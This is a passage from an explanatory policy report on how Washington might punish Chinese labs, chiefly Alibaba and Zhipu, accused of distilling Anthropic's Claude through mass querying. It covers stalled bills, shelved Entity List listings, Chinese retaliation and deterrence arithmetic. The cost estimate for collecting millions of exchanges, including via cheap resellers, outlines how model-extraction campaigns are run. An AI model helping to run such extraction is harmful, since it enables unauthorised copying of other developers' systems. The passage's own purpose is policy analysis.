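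Congressional leaders had not released that final bill by December 4. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that they had agreed to include three measures on AI chips and chip-making equipment, but does not mention the BLADE Act. Neither distillation bill had become law. If the bills do not pass before this Congress ends in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one, in which Democrats will control both houses.

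Among the three requests in Anthropic's letter, tighter chip controls are the closest to becoming law. Hoefer had argued that chip restrictions could not stop this kind of copying.

### Why the administration has held back

In mid-June, within days of Anthropic's letter, Reuters reported that more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had been due to go on the Entity List. Uren writes that the administration did not add them because it wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. There is no indication that Alibaba was among the companies or that most of the planned listings concerned distillation. But if concern about trade relations stopped those listings, it could easily stop one for Alibaba too.

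China has ways to retaliate. The most serious, according to Just Security, is controls on critical minerals, because the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths itself. After the September advisory, China promised "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations to contain Chinese AI developers, according to Tom's Hardware. As part of a trade truce, the United States had suspended until November 2026 a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies.

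American companies would also bear some of the burden. Cloud providers would have to screen customers for links to listed labs. If the president froze Alibaba's assets, companies that had built products on its freely available Qwen models would have to find out whether they could keep using the models.

The government has also been inconsistent in its treatment of Alibaba. Lau and colleagues report that, according to licensing records, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 75,000 advanced chips to the company by May 11, almost three weeks into the alleged campaign. None of those chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted such sales. In June the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, and Alibaba has sued over the decision. That dispute is about alleged military ties, not Claude. The listing mainly restricts defence procurement and does not freeze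 assets, but it may make investors and business partners more cautious. It also leaves Alibaba more exposed if Washington later adds penalties for distillation.

### Would penalties deter a company like Alibaba?

Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that foreign rivals can stay six to 12 months behind American companies while spending 5 to 10 per cent as much. Distillation may be cheap, but Harrigan was describing a strategy he suspects rivals of using, and a lab still has to pay for chips, engineers and most of its training.

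The cost of collecting the answers is easier to estimate. Suppose each of the 151 million exchanges in the September report contained 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. (Both numbers are assumptions; programming agents resend a lot of material with each request.) When Anthropic launched Opus 4.6, it charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so each exchange would cost 7.5 cents:

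$$151 \text{ million} \times \$0.075 \approx \$11.3 \text{ million}.$$

At resellers' usual price of 15 cents for a dollar's worth of use, the total falls to about $1.7 million. Either sum is trivial for Alibaba, as would be a fine of similar size.

A penalty deters only if its cost, multiplied by the chance of incurring it, exceeds the gain. If distillation were worth $200 million to Alibaba and the chance of punishment were 5 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion. Washington could probably impose a loss that large by cutting Alibaba off from American investors. But it is doubtful that the chance of punishment is as high as 5 per cent, given what happened in June.

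Just Security argues that sanctions should remain optional, because the president can then offer to withhold them from a lab that stops. That is sound bargaining if the lab believes the threat. But the president could also trade the sanctions away for something else, and a Chinese lab that has watched Washington shelve more than 100 listings has good reason to expect this. Mandatory sanctions would be more credible, but they would give Beijing a grievance that no president could bargain over.

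Zhipu's record is also discouraging. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and Anthropic alleges that Zhipu made more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude in June and July 2026. This is a limited test, since Zhipu could not have got off the list by leaving Claude alone. If anything, a company already under restrictions has less to lose. Alibaba has much more to lose, so a specific threat with a clear way to avoid it might work better. But it might also push Alibaba to buy other people's conversations with Claude, which would be harder to prove.
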